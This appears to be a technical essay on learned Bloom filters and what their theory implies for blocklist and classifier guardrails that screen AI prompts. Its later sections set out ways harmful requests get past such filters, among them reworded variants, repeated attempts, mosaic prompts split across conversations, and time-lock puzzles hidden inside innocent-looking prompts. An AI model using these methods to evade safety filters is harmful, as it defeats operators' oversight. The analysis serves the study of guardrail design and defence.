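| 10% | 50% | 2.3 | 1.06 |

A classifier that misses only 10% of keys needs a small backup filter because there is little to store. As the classifier misses more keys, the optimal backup filter grows and then shrinks. With *F*ₚ at 1%, its size peaks at about 5.5 bits per key, when the classifier misses roughly 72% of keys. When the classifier misses nearly all keys, the memory is more useful in the initial filter.

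The optimal backup filter is larger when the classifier produces fewer wrongful flags. At a miss rate of 50%, lowering *F*ₚ from 1% to 0.1% raises the optimal size from 4.8 to 7.2 bits. The backup filter has to produce fewer false positives too, because the classifier now contributes so few.

The classifier with the largest backup filter in the table, at 8.8 bits, misses 90% of the keys and saves only 0.76 bits per key. A large backup filter therefore doesn't show that the classifier saves much space.

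### How small the classifier has to be

So far the classifier has been free. To count its memory, let *s* be its size in bits divided by the number of keys. A fair comparison gives a plain Bloom filter the same total memory, *b* + *s* bits per key, and therefore a false positive rate of α^(*b* + *s*). Putting the optimal *b*₂ into the formula for *R* reduces the bracket to *F*ₚ/(1 − *F*ₙ), so the sandwich wins when

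α^(*b*₁) × *F*ₚ/(1 − *F*ₙ) ≤ α^(*b* + *s*).

Taking logarithms to base α reverses the inequality, because α is less than 1:

*s* ≤ log_α [*F*ₚ/(1 − *F*ₙ)] − optimal *b*₂.

In the worked example, the limit is 8.14 − 4.78 = 3.36 bits per key, as in the table. It doesn't depend on the budget, provided there is enough memory for an initial filter. Without the initial filter, the limit falls as the budget grows. It is about 1.5 bits per key when the backup filter uses 8 bits, and at 10 bits no classifier is small enough.

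*Partitioned Learned Bloom Filters* (Vaidya, Kraska and colleagues, 2020) derives the same limit more generally, while designing a filter that treats several ranges of scores separately. It shows that the largest possible memory saving is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the scores of keys and non-keys, so the saving is limited by how well the classifier separates the two. In the example, the threshold splits the keys 50 to 50 and the non-keys 99 to 1, and the divergence between those splits is 2.33 bits. Multiplying by 1.44, the factor by which a standard Bloom filter exceeds the theoretical minimum size, gives 3.36 again.

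The phishing classifier passes this test easily. Its 0.026 MB, spread over 1.7 million keys, comes to 0.12 bits per key, and the limit for its error rates is about 3.5 bits. The list is long, but its entries follow a pattern that a tiny model can capture. Learned filters will do well wherever a classifier can stay small while the list grows. In Mitzenmacher's extreme case, the keys are consecutive integers, and two numbers describe the whole set, however large it is.

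Guard models, the large classifiers that screen prompts, are far too big to save memory on a blocklist of the roughly 24,000 malicious prompts that Majhi and colleagues pooled. At a saving of 3.36 bits per key, a classifier for that list would have to fit in about 10 kilobytes, enough for some 5,000 parameters. The 258 MB Mamba-130M classifier would save memory only on a list of more than 615 million keys.

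Even with the better error rates in the first row of the table, Mamba-130M would need 260 million keys to break even. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the original requirement only to about 154 million. A plain Bloom filter takes 28.8 bits per key at a one-in-a-million false positive rate, and even a perfect classifier can't save more than that, so Mamba-130M with 16-bit parameters would need at least 72 million keys.

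A guard model therefore can't be justified as a compressed blocklist. Operators use one to classify prompts that aren't on any list, but in the theory, every flag on such a prompt is an error.

### When a measured false positive rate can be trusted

All of these calculations assume *F*ₚ is known. In practice, someone has to measure it by running the classifier on a sample of non-keys, and the measurement is useful only if it also holds for future queries. Unlike a plain Bloom filter's false positive rate, a classifier's false positive rate changes with the kind of queries it receives.

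Mitzenmacher proves a theorem about when the measurement carries over. Suppose that a test set *T* and a set of future queries *Q* are both random samples from the same distribution of non-keys. Let *X* and *Y* be the false positive rates of the learned filter on *T* and *Q*. Then, for any gap ε,

Pr(|*X* − *Y*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−ε²|*T*|/2) + 2e^(−ε²|*Q*|/2),

where |*T*| and |*Q*| are the numbers of items in the two sets.

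The proof uses a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. Every item drawn from the distribution has the same probability of being a false positive, so *X* and *Y* are both likely to be close to that probability. If they differ by ε, either *X* or *Y* must be off by at least ε/2, and the bound being proved has one term for each case.

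With 100,000 items in each set, the chance that the rates differ by a percentage point or more is at most 2.7%. With a million in each, it is negligible. When false positives are rare, the two rates will normally be much closer than the bound requires. The operator can also try several thresholds on the same test set, since all of the measured rates will be close to their true values with high probability.

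The test set and future queries must come from the same distribution. The non-keys used to train the classifier can come from anywhere, although a representative training set may produce a better classifier. An operator can therefore train on whatever examples are available, but has to test on a sample of real traffic.

The theorem guarantees very little if the queries change after the test. Mitzenmacher illustrates this with a set of 1,000 keys, all whole numbers below 1,000,000. Half are random numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, and the rest are spread over the remaining range. A sensible classifier flags everything between 1,000 and 2,000, which catches 500 keys and wrongly flags the roughly 500 other numbers there.

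If queries come evenly from the whole range, those 500 numbers make up about 0.05% of the non-keys. (The paper gives 0.0002, or 0.02%, which is too low.) If users start asking only about numbers below 100,000, the same 500 numbers make up about 0.5% of the non-keys in that range, so the classifier's false positive rate rises tenfold even though the classifier and the keys haven't changed. If users ask only about numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, the rate is 100%.

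Kraska and colleagues saw a related effect in their phishing test: a classifier helps less when the non-keys are harder to tell from the keys. The 36% saving was for a mixture of random and whitelisted addresses. When they tuned and tested the filter on random addresses alone, it saved 60%. With only the whitelisted addresses that could be mistaken for phishing pages, it saved 21%.

Mitzenmacher (2018), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures*, expects difficult queries to be common in security, where the items people look up often resemble the ones on the list. An attacker who knows the keys of a learned filter can also make up items that resemble them and expect many to score highly, without ever seeing the classifier. With a plain Bloom filter, an attacker who knows the keys but not the hash functions can't predict which other items will match.

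The initial filter limits the damage, because its false positive rate doesn't depend on the queries. Even if the classifier flagged every item it received, the sandwich in the worked example, with 8 bits per key in total, would report only the 21% of non-keys that pass the initial filter. The original learned filter would report all non-keys, and a plain Bloom filter with the same 8 bits would report 2.1%. An operator who chooses the sandwich gets a fifth of the plain filter's false positives if the queries resemble those in the test, but risks up to ten times as many if they don't.

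## How well has that theory held up in tests?

Later test results match Mitzenmacher's formula, but the same work also produced designs that need less memory than the sandwich. In a broad 2026 comparison, learned filters performed very well when queries matched their training data but erratically when they didn't.

### When the initial filter gets no memory

In *Adaptive Learned Bloom Filter (Ada-BF)*, Dai and Shrivastava (2019) tested the sandwich on two security datasets. One contains 485,730 web addresses, and its keys are the roughly 80,000 malicious ones. The classifier was a small random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on the answer, using 17 features of each address, such as the length of the host name. The two Bloom filters had a combined 200 to 500 kilobits, or 2.5 to 6.25 bits per key.

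At each budget, Dai and Shrivastava searched for the best threshold and used Mitzenmacher's formula to divide the memory between the initial and backup filters. The optimal backup filter was always bigger than the whole budget, so the initial filter got no memory and the sandwiched design became an ordinary learned Bloom filter.

This happened because the formula treats *F*ₚ and *F*ₙ as fixed, but in practice the threshold determines both. With a higher threshold, the classifier wrongly flags fewer non-keys but misses more keys, and both changes usually require a larger backup filter.

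A high threshold can still be the better choice, as a hypothetical classifier with two possible thresholds shows:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Non-keys wrongly flagged (*F*ₚ) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Keys missed (*F*ₙ) | 50% | 60% |
| Optimal backup filter (bits per key) | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| False positive rate at 6.25 bits per key | 0.99% | 0.77% |
| False positive rate at 12 bits per key | 0.062% | 0.039% |

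The higher threshold performs better at both budgets. At 6.25 bits per key, its backup filter uses all the memory and would use more if more were available. At 12 bits, 3.9 bits are left for an initial filter. The result on web addresses therefore matches what the formula predicts for a tight budget.

The other dataset has 96,724 infected files as keys and 41,323 clean files. The classifier was right 98% of the time on this data, compared with 93% for web addresses. A classifier that misses 2% of keys and wrongly flags 2% of non-keys needs a backup filter of only about 0.3 bits per key, which leaves room for an initial filter even in a small budget. Dai and Shrivastava found that the initial filter helped on this data as the budget grew, but only modestly. The designs with and without it both needed about 300 kilobits to reach a false positive rate of 0.2%.

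The games company Roblox also adopted the sandwich for joining large database tables, after finding that only about one key in three appeared in both.

### A backup filter for each range of scores

The sandwich checks only whether a score reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it treats an item that scores 0.45 exactly like one that scores 0.05, although the first is much more likely to be a key.

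Dai and Shrivastava's design, Ada-BF, divides the scores into several ranges and checks low-scoring items with more hash functions. Most non-keys have low scores, so extra checks there prevent the most false positives. With 500 kilobits of filter memory, Ada-BF produced 81% fewer false positives on the web addresses than the sandwich did. On the virus data, it reached a 0.2% false-positive rate with about 150 kilobits, half as much as the sandwich needed.

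Ada-BF chooses its ranges by rules of thumb. The partitioned learned Bloom filter of Vaidya and colleagues gives each range a separate backup filter and calculates how accurate each one should be. If a range contains a share *g* of the keys and a share *h* of the non-keys, and the target for the whole structure is *F*, the best false positive rate for that range's filter is

*f* = *F* × *g*/*h*.

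If the formula gives a range a rate above 1, that range needs no filter, and the structure treats every item in it as a key. The range then adds fewer false positives than the formula allowed for, so the other ranges can have slightly higher rates.

The classifier from the earlier worked example puts 50% of keys and 1% of non-keys above its threshold. For an overall rate of 0.1%, the two filters should have these rates:

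- **Above the threshold:** 0.1% × 0.50/0.01 = 5%.
- **Below the threshold:** 0.1% × 0.50/0.99 = 0.0505%.

Together they take 11.0 bits per key.

A sandwich with the same target has an initial filter with a 5% false positive rate and a backup filter with a rate of 1/99. A high-scoring non-key has a 5% chance of passing the initial filter, and the classifier then accepts it. A low-scoring non-key has to pass both filters, which has a probability of 5% × 1/99, or 0.0505%. These are the same two rates as before, and the sandwich also takes 11.0 bits per key, so it is the partitioned design with only two ranges.

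Dividing the scores into more ranges makes better use of them. Vaidya and colleagues used five ranges and measured the total memory, including the classifier, needed for a false positive rate of 0.1%. On a list of 103,520 malicious web addresses, the sandwich needed 3.3 times as much memory as the partitioned filter, and Ada-BF needed 2.5 times as much. On EMBER, a public collection of malware records, the ratios were only 1.2 and 1.1. The classifier was weaker there, with an F1 score of 0.85 compared with 0.97 for web addresses, so its scores were less informative. Four to six ranges gave most of the benefit.

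The partitioned filter's disadvantage is that it must run the classifier on every query to get a score. In the example above, the sandwich would reject 95% of non-keys before they reached the classifier. Vaidya and colleagues point out that if every range has a filter, an operator can recover this saving in computation without using more memory. The operator adds an initial filter whose false positive rate equals the highest of the ranges' rates, then divides each range's rate by that number.

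### Choosing the size of the classifier

All these designs start with a finished classifier. Sato and Matsui (2025), in *Cascaded Learned Bloom Filter for Optimizing Model-Filter Size Balance and Fast Rejection*, also choose how large it should be. They train up to 100 small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and keep only as many as are worth their memory. Bloom filters sit between the trees, and a query passes through them as follows:

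1. A Bloom filter checks the query before the next tree runs. If it doesn't match, the structure reports at once that it is not a key.
2. If it matches, the tree runs and updates the query's score.
3. If the score is already high, a separate Bloom filter makes the final decision. Otherwise the query goes on to the next filter and tree.
4. After the last tree, a partitioned set of backup filters decides.

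On EMBER, at a false positive rate of 0.5%, this cascade used 17% less memory than the best partitioned filter in the test. Sato and Matsui ran the partitioned filter with 1, 10 and 100 trees, while the cascade often ended up with 20 to 60 on this data. A partitioned filter with a better-chosen number of trees might have narrowed the gap.

The gains in speed were larger. On Higgs, a particle-physics dataset with 5.8 million keys, the cascade rejected non-keys 14.6 times faster than a partitioned filter of about the same size. With small neural networks in place of trees, it was 65 times faster. The sandwich also rejected non-keys faster than the partitioned filter, but it needed more memory. Its smallest version on EMBER took 465 kB, compared with 321 kB for the smallest cascade.

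Sato and Matsui's method also lets users set the weight given to speed relative to memory. When only speed counted, it discarded the classifier and left a plain Bloom filter. At the other extreme, on a set of easily recognised network attacks, the cascade needed 3.3 kB for a 1% false positive rate, while a plain Bloom filter needed 1,684 kB.

The method depends on a classifier made of many small parts that can each give a provisional score. Sato and Matsui write that it doesn't directly apply to a single large neural network, which rules out most guard models.

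In *Ensemble Learned Bloom Filters*, Lin and Chen (2025) replace one classifier with several smaller ones, each with a tuned backup filter, and report better results in the same space on three tasks. When Sato and Matsui tested this design with its recommended settings, it sometimes beat a partitioned filter whose classifier was too large, but it did worse than the cascade on memory and speed.

*Learning Filters with Certainty* (Banoun, Menasché and Rottenstreich, 2026) uses counting Bloom filters, whose counters give more information than a yes or no. Storing a key raises all of its counters, so higher counts are stronger evidence that a match is real. In a simulation with 1,000 keys among 10,000 items, a match had a 34% chance of being real if all three of its counters were at 1, and a 51% chance if one of them was at 2.

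Banoun and colleagues propose four ways to combine these counts with a classifier's score, including two sandwich designs that put a plain filter before the classifier and a counting filter after it. All four can reject a stored key if the evidence for it looks weak, so they lose the guarantee that makes a Bloom filter useful for known attacks, which is that it never rejects a stored key. The simulation tested only the counters, not the four designs, and how to divide memory among the parts remains an open question.

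### Filters that learn from their mistakes

Sabale and colleagues compared learned filters with two other designs, stacked and adaptive filters, which reduce false positives without a classifier.

A **stacked filter** alternates layers of keys with layers of known false positives. Suppose an operator has 100,000 keys and a sample of 10,000 common non-key queries, and every layer has a 1% false positive rate. The first layer stores all the keys. About 100 of the common queries match it by accident, and the second layer stores those. About 1,000 keys then match the second layer by accident, so the third layer stores those keys.

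A query that doesn't match the first layer is not a key. If it matches the first layer but not the second, the filter reports it as a key. If it matches both, the third layer determines the result. The filter never misses a key, and its false positive rate for the common queries in the sample falls from 1% to about 0.01%. The rate stays close to 1% for other queries, so the design works only if the operator knows which queries to expect.

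An **adaptive filter** corrects itself while in use. It stores a short fingerprint of each key, the first few bits of the key's hash. If a key's hash begins 01101 and the filter stores only 0110, a non-key whose hash begins 01100 will match. Once something reports the error, the filter lengthens the stored fingerprint so that the non-key no longer matches. To do this, it has to look up the original key in the reverse map, a full table of keys that is usually stored on disk.

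A guardrail's nearest equivalent to either design is an exception list of harmless prompts that it has wrongly blocked before.

### The 2026 comparison

Sabale and colleagues used four datasets. The table's last column gives the accuracy of the decision tree inside the learned filters in one sample run.

| Dataset | Keys | Number of keys | Number of non-keys | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
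| URL | Malicious web addresses | 55,681 | 107,117 | 96% |
| Ember | Malware file hashes | 400,000 | 400,000 | 97% |
| Shalla | Web addresses on a blocklist | 2,926,705 | 979,223 | 71% |
| Caida | Network records using the UDP protocol | 1,196,194 | 7,297,780 | 97% |

Sabale and colleagues tested two learned filters, Ada-BF and the partitioned filter. They left out the sandwiched filter because those two and the stacked filter had all beaten it in earlier tests. They built an adaptive filter at each of seven sizes, then gave each competing filter the same total space, including any classifier. The adaptive filter's reverse map takes additional space, though an operator who keeps the original list already stores most of what the map needs.

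When each item was queried once, the partitioned filter did best, with the stacked filter close behind. At best, learned filters had about a hundredth as many false positives as competing filters. The test favoured learned filters because the classifier had trained on 30% of the non-keys used in it. Sato and Matsui tested with only non-keys that were unseen in training.

**Random repeats.** With 10 million random queries, the learned filters' results barely changed, but the adaptive filter began to catch up. It did especially well on the URL dataset, where each address was queried about 61 times on average, so one correction prevented many later errors. In the Caida dataset, each item was queried only about 1.2 times.

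Another test made a few items very popular. The item at rank *i* appeared in proportion to 1/*i*^1.5, so the most popular item would account for about 38% of all queries. The learned filters' false positive rates became erratic, coming close to 50% in the worst case on Shalla and close to zero in some runs on other datasets. Adding memory sometimes raised the rate from 1% to over 40%. A learned filter makes the same mistake every time an item is queried, so the rate depended heavily on whether the newly trained classifier was wrong about a popular item. A guardrail that wrongly flags a common question similarly blocks everyone who asks it.

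Stacked and adaptive filters kept their rates low in this test. The stacked filter had already seen the first quarter of the queries with their correct answers, and those queries almost certainly included the popular items. The adaptive filter could correct an error after making it once.

To test the filters against hostile queries, Sabale and colleagues recorded each filter's false positives during the first five million queries and repeated them during the next five million, until the repeats made up between 2% and 10% of the total. A filter that can't change gets every repeat wrong, so its false positive rate is at least 10% at the highest setting. Learned and stacked filters both failed in this way. The adaptive filter's rate stayed roughly constant and was up to 1,000 times lower.

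That advantage depends on reliable feedback. A database can supply it automatically, because a match was false if the lookup finds no record. A guardrail has no such check, so a person or another model has to decide whether a block was a mistake.

Sabale and colleagues also tested the filters on a changing list. They replaced a fifth of the keys at a time with former non-keys until none of the original keys remained, then reversed the process, rebuilding every filter after each change. Retraining greatly improved the learned filters on Caida but generally made them worse on URL and Ember. Without retraining, the learned filters' false positive rates were sometimes about 1,000 times the adaptive filter's. The rebuilt stacked filter did best overall, while the adaptive filter's errors jumped after each change and then fell quickly.

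This test is harsher than most blocklists would face, because it puts harmless addresses on a list of malicious ones, which destroys the pattern the classifier is supposed to learn. New jailbreaks will usually resemble old ones more than those harmless addresses resemble malicious ones. Slow retraining is a more general problem. Even the faster of the two learned filters took at least 100 times as long to build as a stacked or adaptive filter, mainly because of training.

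### More space for the classifier, and slower lookups

In one experiment, Sabale and colleagues fixed the total size of each learned filter and gave its classifier, a random forest, a growing share of that space. The false positive rate eventually rose on all four datasets, and it went well above 10% when the classifier took most of the space. A larger classifier makes fewer mistakes, but the gains shrink as it grows, and it takes memory that the backup filters need. The result fits the limit on classifier size in Mitzenmacher's theory.

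The tests also support Mitzenmacher's early judgement that learned filters suit queries from a stable source that an operator can sample in advance. Even then, the classifier takes time to run. Lookups in the learned filters were 1,000 to 10,000 times slower than in the adaptive filter, not counting the time to extract features such as the length of an address.

Part of this gap probably exists because the learned filters ran in Python, while their rivals ran in C and C++, which are much faster. Sabale and colleagues argue that the gap is too large for the language alone to explain, because running the classifier took far longer than checking the backup filters. But Sato and Matsui wrote their cascade in C++, and on one dataset it rejected non-keys in an average of about 30 nanoseconds. A small learned filter can therefore be fast if its code is efficient and it rejects most items early.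 Guard models are far larger, so they will be much slower than a list lookup in any programming language.

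## Where does set membership fail for open-ended prompts?

Learned Bloom filter theory is useful for guardrails only where recognising a stored item amounts to stopping a harmful request, which is often not the case for open-ended prompts. The mismatch is most serious for harmful prompts that nobody has listed. In Mitzenmacher's model these are non-keys, so blocking one is an error, and the design with the fewest errors lets most of them through.

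### Nobody can list every harmful prompt

The theory assumes a finite list of keys that the operator holds in full. Suppose an attacker's request has 20 words, and each word has two synonyms that work equally well. With three options in each position, the request has 3^20 versions, or about 3.5 billion. A Bloom filter with a one-in-a-million false positive rate would need 12.5 GB to hold them all, compared with 3.6 MB for a list of a million prompts. Adding one more replaceable word would triple the size.

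Listing only some of the versions barely helps. If the blocklist holds a million of them and the attacker picks one at random, it will be on the list about one time in 3,500.

If texts have a maximum length, the number of possible texts is finite. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that an error-free filter for a model's outputs therefore exists in principle, because a large enough table could hold the correct verdict on every possible output. But someone would have to fill in the table, and even 20 characters drawn from 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10^28 strings.

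### Harm often depends on more than the string

A Bloom filter gives the same result every time it checks the same string, but whether a request is harmful can depend on who sends it and why. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a chatbot the same question about the lethal dose of a common medicine. Ten intend to hurt someone, and the other 990 are nurses, carers and worried parents. If the operator adds the question to the blocklist, the guardrail wrongly blocks 990 people, and if the operator leaves it off, the guardrail misses ten. Adding memory would not change either number, and neither would using a better classifier that reads only the question.

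The operator could instead use the whole conversation and details of the user's account as the key. Harmful and harmless cases would then have different keys, but conversations rarely repeat word for word, so the list would almost never match anything. A classifier can use this context better because it doesn't need an exact match.

Harm can also be spread over several requests. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe "mosaic prompts", in which someone requests harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combines them into something harmful. One of their examples is a malicious program made of functions that each have ordinary uses. None of the requests belongs on a blocklist, and a filter that examines one conversation at a time can't detect the combination. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited because the attacker has to know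 how the pieces fit together, and someone who already knows that may learn little from the model.

### Attackers choose their queries

A false positive rate measured on a test set is reliable only if future queries come from the same distribution. Ordinary traffic may change slowly enough for this to be roughly true, but attackers look for prompts that the filter misses and then send more of them.

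Amer and colleagues give a simple bound on the resulting damage. If attackers send a share *a* of all requests, succeed with probability *s*, and cause a loss of at least *L* each time, the expected loss per request is at least

*a* × *s* × *L*.

This holds no matter how low the filter's average error rate on ordinary traffic is. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and 10% of those succeed, a service with 10 million requests a day will have 100 successful attacks a day.

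Attackers can also try again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker may learn from each refusal and do better, or may keep repeating the feature that gives the attack away and do worse. Glukhov and colleagues argue that operators should treat misuse as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring as well as filters.

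### More memory makes the sandwich miss more attacks

The sandwich's initial filter releases any prompt that doesn't match a stored key, so the classifier checks a novel attack (a harmful request that is on no list) only if the attack matches a key by accident.

The calculation below uses Mitzenmacher's model to estimate how many novel attacks the sandwich would catch. It does not appear in Mitzenmacher's paper, and the figures are not test results.

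Let *c* be the share of novel attacks that the classifier would flag if it examined them all. A novel attack gets past the initial filter with probability α^(*b*₁). The guardrail then blocks it if the classifier flags it or the backup filter matches it by accident. The share of novel attacks caught is therefore

*N* = α^(*b*₁) × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × α^(*b*₂/*F*ₙ)].

This is the earlier formula for the false positive rate with *c* in place of *F*ₚ.

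The earlier worked example had a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of non-keys (*F*ₚ = 0.01) and misses half the keys (*F*ₙ = 0.5). Here the 1% applies to benign prompts, and the classifier also catches half of novel attacks (*c* = 0.5). With 8 bits per key, the best division gives 3.22 bits to the initial filter and 4.78 to the backup filter. Only 21.3% of novel attacks then get as far as the classifier, and the backup filter accidentally matches one in 99 of those that the classifier misses:

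*N* = 0.213 × [0.5 + 0.5 × 1/99] = 10.8%.

Without an initial filter, every novel attack reaches the classifier and the guardrail catches 50%.

| Budget (bits per key) | Novel attacks caught, no initial filter | Novel attacks caught, sandwich | Benign prompts blocked, no initial filter | Benign prompts blocked, sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51.1% | 51.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 10.8% | 1.05% | 0.43% |
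| 10 | 50.0% | 4.1% | 1.01% | 0.16% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 0.2% | 1.00% | 0.009% |

At 4 bits per key, the best division gives no memory to an initial filter, so the two designs are identical. Once there is enough memory for an initial filter, a larger budget makes the guardrail worse at stopping novel attacks. With unlimited memory, the sandwich would become an exact lookup of the list and catch no novel attacks.

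A better classifier can't solve this. Even one that recognised every novel attack would catch only 21.3% of them at 8 bits per key, because the initial filter would release the rest before they reached the classifier.

The sandwich blocks fewer benign prompts, but it does so wastefully. Accidental matches are random, so the initial filter releases the same proportion of harmful and harmless unlisted prompts. At 8 bits per key, this is equivalent to switching off the classifier for a random 79% of unlisted prompts. Raising the classifier's threshold would also reduce wrongful blocks, but it would release the lowest-scoring flagged prompts first, which are the least likely to be harmful if the scores are accurate.

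How much the initial filter reduces the overall catch rate depends on the share of attacks missing from the list. In the earlier hypothetical, 60 of the 100 harmful requests were listed and 40 were not. Without an initial filter, this guardrail would catch 80 attacks, including all 60 listed ones and 20 of the others. The sandwich would catch about 64 at 8 bits per key and 62 at 10 bits. If only one attack in 100 were unlisted, the guardrail would catch 99.5% without the initial filter and 99.1% with it at 8 bits.

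Removing the initial filter doesn't fix every learned design. The partitioned filter of Vaidya and colleagues can check even high-scoring items against a Bloom filter. In the earlier example with an overall target of 0.1%, the Bloom filter for items above the threshold had a false positive rate of 5%, so a novel attack that the classifier correctly flagged would have only a 5% chance of being reported as a key. That design would catch about 2.5% of novel attacks overall.

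### Bloom filter security is about the opposite error

Researchers have also studied Bloom filters under attack, but the adversary in their models wants a false positive. One example from Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, is an email system that keeps its approved senders in a Bloom filter and marks everyone else's messages as spam. A spammer whose address matches by accident gets through. Naor and Yogev define security with a game:

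1. The adversary chooses a set of keys, and the system builds a filter for it.
2. The adversary makes up to *t* queries and sees each result before choosing the next query.
3. The adversary names a new item that is neither a key nor one of the earlier queries.
4. The adversary wins if the filter reports a match for that item.

The filter is secure if no adversary can win with probability above a chosen limit ε. The usual analysis of Bloom filters can't guarantee this because it assumes that queries don't depend on earlier results.

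Naor and Yogev solve this by scrambling each item with a secret key before storing it or looking it up. The scrambling uses a pseudorandom permutation, a reversible function whose results look random to anyone without the key. The filter needs extra memory only for the key, and common processors have built-in instructions that make the scrambling fast. Naor and Yogev also proved that this kind of security requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If no such functions existed, an adversary could defeat any Bloom filter that took less space than an exact list.

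*Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) extends the game to learned filters, where the classifier gives an adversary new ways to create false positives, such as making small changes to an item that already produces one. The paper covers adversaries who choose every query and others who choose only a fraction of them.

They also adapt a stricter game that lets the adversary decline to guess. A correct guess earns 1/ε points, a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε), and passing scores zero. With ε at 1%, a correct guess earns 100 points and a wrong one loses about 1.01, so blind guessing scores zero on average. The filter is secure if no adversary can expect to score noticeably above zero.

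The option to pass matters if a filter has a small chance of failing and matching everything. An adversary who must always bet will rarely benefit from this failure, but one who can pass will bet only after discovering it. In *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, Tirmazi (2025) proved that a standard Bloom filter protected by a secret pseudorandom function fails the stricter test, which allows passing, in all practical cases.

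Someone attacking a blocklist wants the opposite result, a harmful prompt that doesn't match. That isn't a win in any of these games. The definitions require every stored key to match, and a non-match is the correct result for an unlisted item. A guarantee that limits the spammer's success rate to ε therefore gives the blocklist's attacker a success rate of at least 1 − ε. If ε is 1%, at least 99% of unlisted wordings will get past the list.

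One of the secure designs that Almashaqbeh and colleagues propose would be particularly unsuitable for a guardrail. It sends every item to one of two Bloom filters, depending on whether the classifier flags it, and reports a key only if that Bloom filter matches. This stops an adversary who has learned to make the classifier flag non-keys. They don't discuss guardrails, but their design implies that a guardrail built this way would let through almost every novel attack, including those its classifier had correctly flagged.

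These security models do apply if an operator permits only prompts on an approved list. An accidental match then lets an unapproved prompt through, just as it lets spam through in the email example. They are also relevant to sabotage, since someone could find harmless text that a guardrail blocks and plant it in documents that others ask an AI model to read.

### Theoretical limits on any filter

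A classifier doesn't have to treat harm as membership of a list, but theorists have found limits on what any filter can guarantee. Glukhov and colleagues start with Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly judge every piece of code by what the code would do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real systems.

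Their other main result covers outputs of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer when a user asks.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter has no way to tell.
- A transformed harmful answer is as harmful as the original if the user can reverse it.

Suppose a filter permits some outputs and forbids others. Any permitted output could be a forbidden one that has been reversibly transformed. The filter can't rule this out, so it has to forbid the permitted output as well. The only consistent policies are therefore to allow everything or forbid everything.

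This result applies only to filters that see just the output and must never let anything harmful through. It doesn't cover filters that read the prompt, where the request for a transformation might be visible, or filters that read the prompt and answer together, like the Anthropic classifier described by Cunningham and colleagues. It also doesn't estimate how often a real filter would fail.

Amer and colleagues prove a more general result. They call a policy decidable if some algorithm gives the right verdict on every string in finite time. If a model can produce any finite string, an error-free filter exists only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many errors, and a filter that never misses a forbidden output must wrongly block infinitely many permitted ones.

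A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. Amer and colleagues show this with a finite set of strings that accounts for, say, more than 99.9% of a model's outputs. A filter could permit the harmless strings in that set and block everything else. It would never miss a forbidden output, and it would wrongly block an output less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for the average error rate. But this filter is an enormous approved list, and someone would have to judge every string on it correctly.

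### When the filter is cheaper than the model

The limit most relevant to a budget applies to filters that use much less computation than the model they protect. Operators usually want such filters because they are cheaper. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, add that if a filter were as powerful as the model, an operator could use it instead of the model.

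The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, picks a number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The creator can use the primes to compute the remainder much faster.

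For example, let *r* = 2, *n* = 7 × 11 = 77 and *t* = 10. The solver squares *r* ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator divides the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. The creator then computes 2^4 = 16. With much larger numbers, the solver's work can take as long as the creator likes while the shortcut stays fast.

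In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the solution to a puzzle unlocks it. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but a much faster filter can't tell that the prompt contains a puzzle.

Ball and colleagues prove that, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a model that can be attacked with prompts no filter can distinguish from the innocent ones, provided the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings.

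The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. The model in the proof is built to look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds in them, and Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived. They also prove versions of the theorem for filters as powerful as the model, but those assume the model holds a secret key that helps the attacker. None of these results shows what share of real attacks a low-compute filter would miss. In the main construction, the model answers the hidden request in plain language, so a filter on its output could still catch the answer.

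A separate theorem covers output filters, including some that use more computation than the model. It applies when recognising the harm would take far more computation than the filter has. An example might be a complicated business plan whose damaging consequences nobody can quickly work out. The theorem would not apply to plain instructions for making a weapon, because a filter can recognise them from the text.

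A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds small experiments in which hiding requests behind some extra computation generally helped them get past real filters. It concludes that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorems support only the weaker conclusion that a filter much weaker than the model can't guarantee protection in the worst case. Such a filter may still stop most attacks people actually send.

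Direct evidence for a minimum failure rate is weak. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) reports that several current models still produced some harmful output when their filters had larger query budgets. But the experiments identified harm by keyword matching, which can flag harmless answers as harmful.

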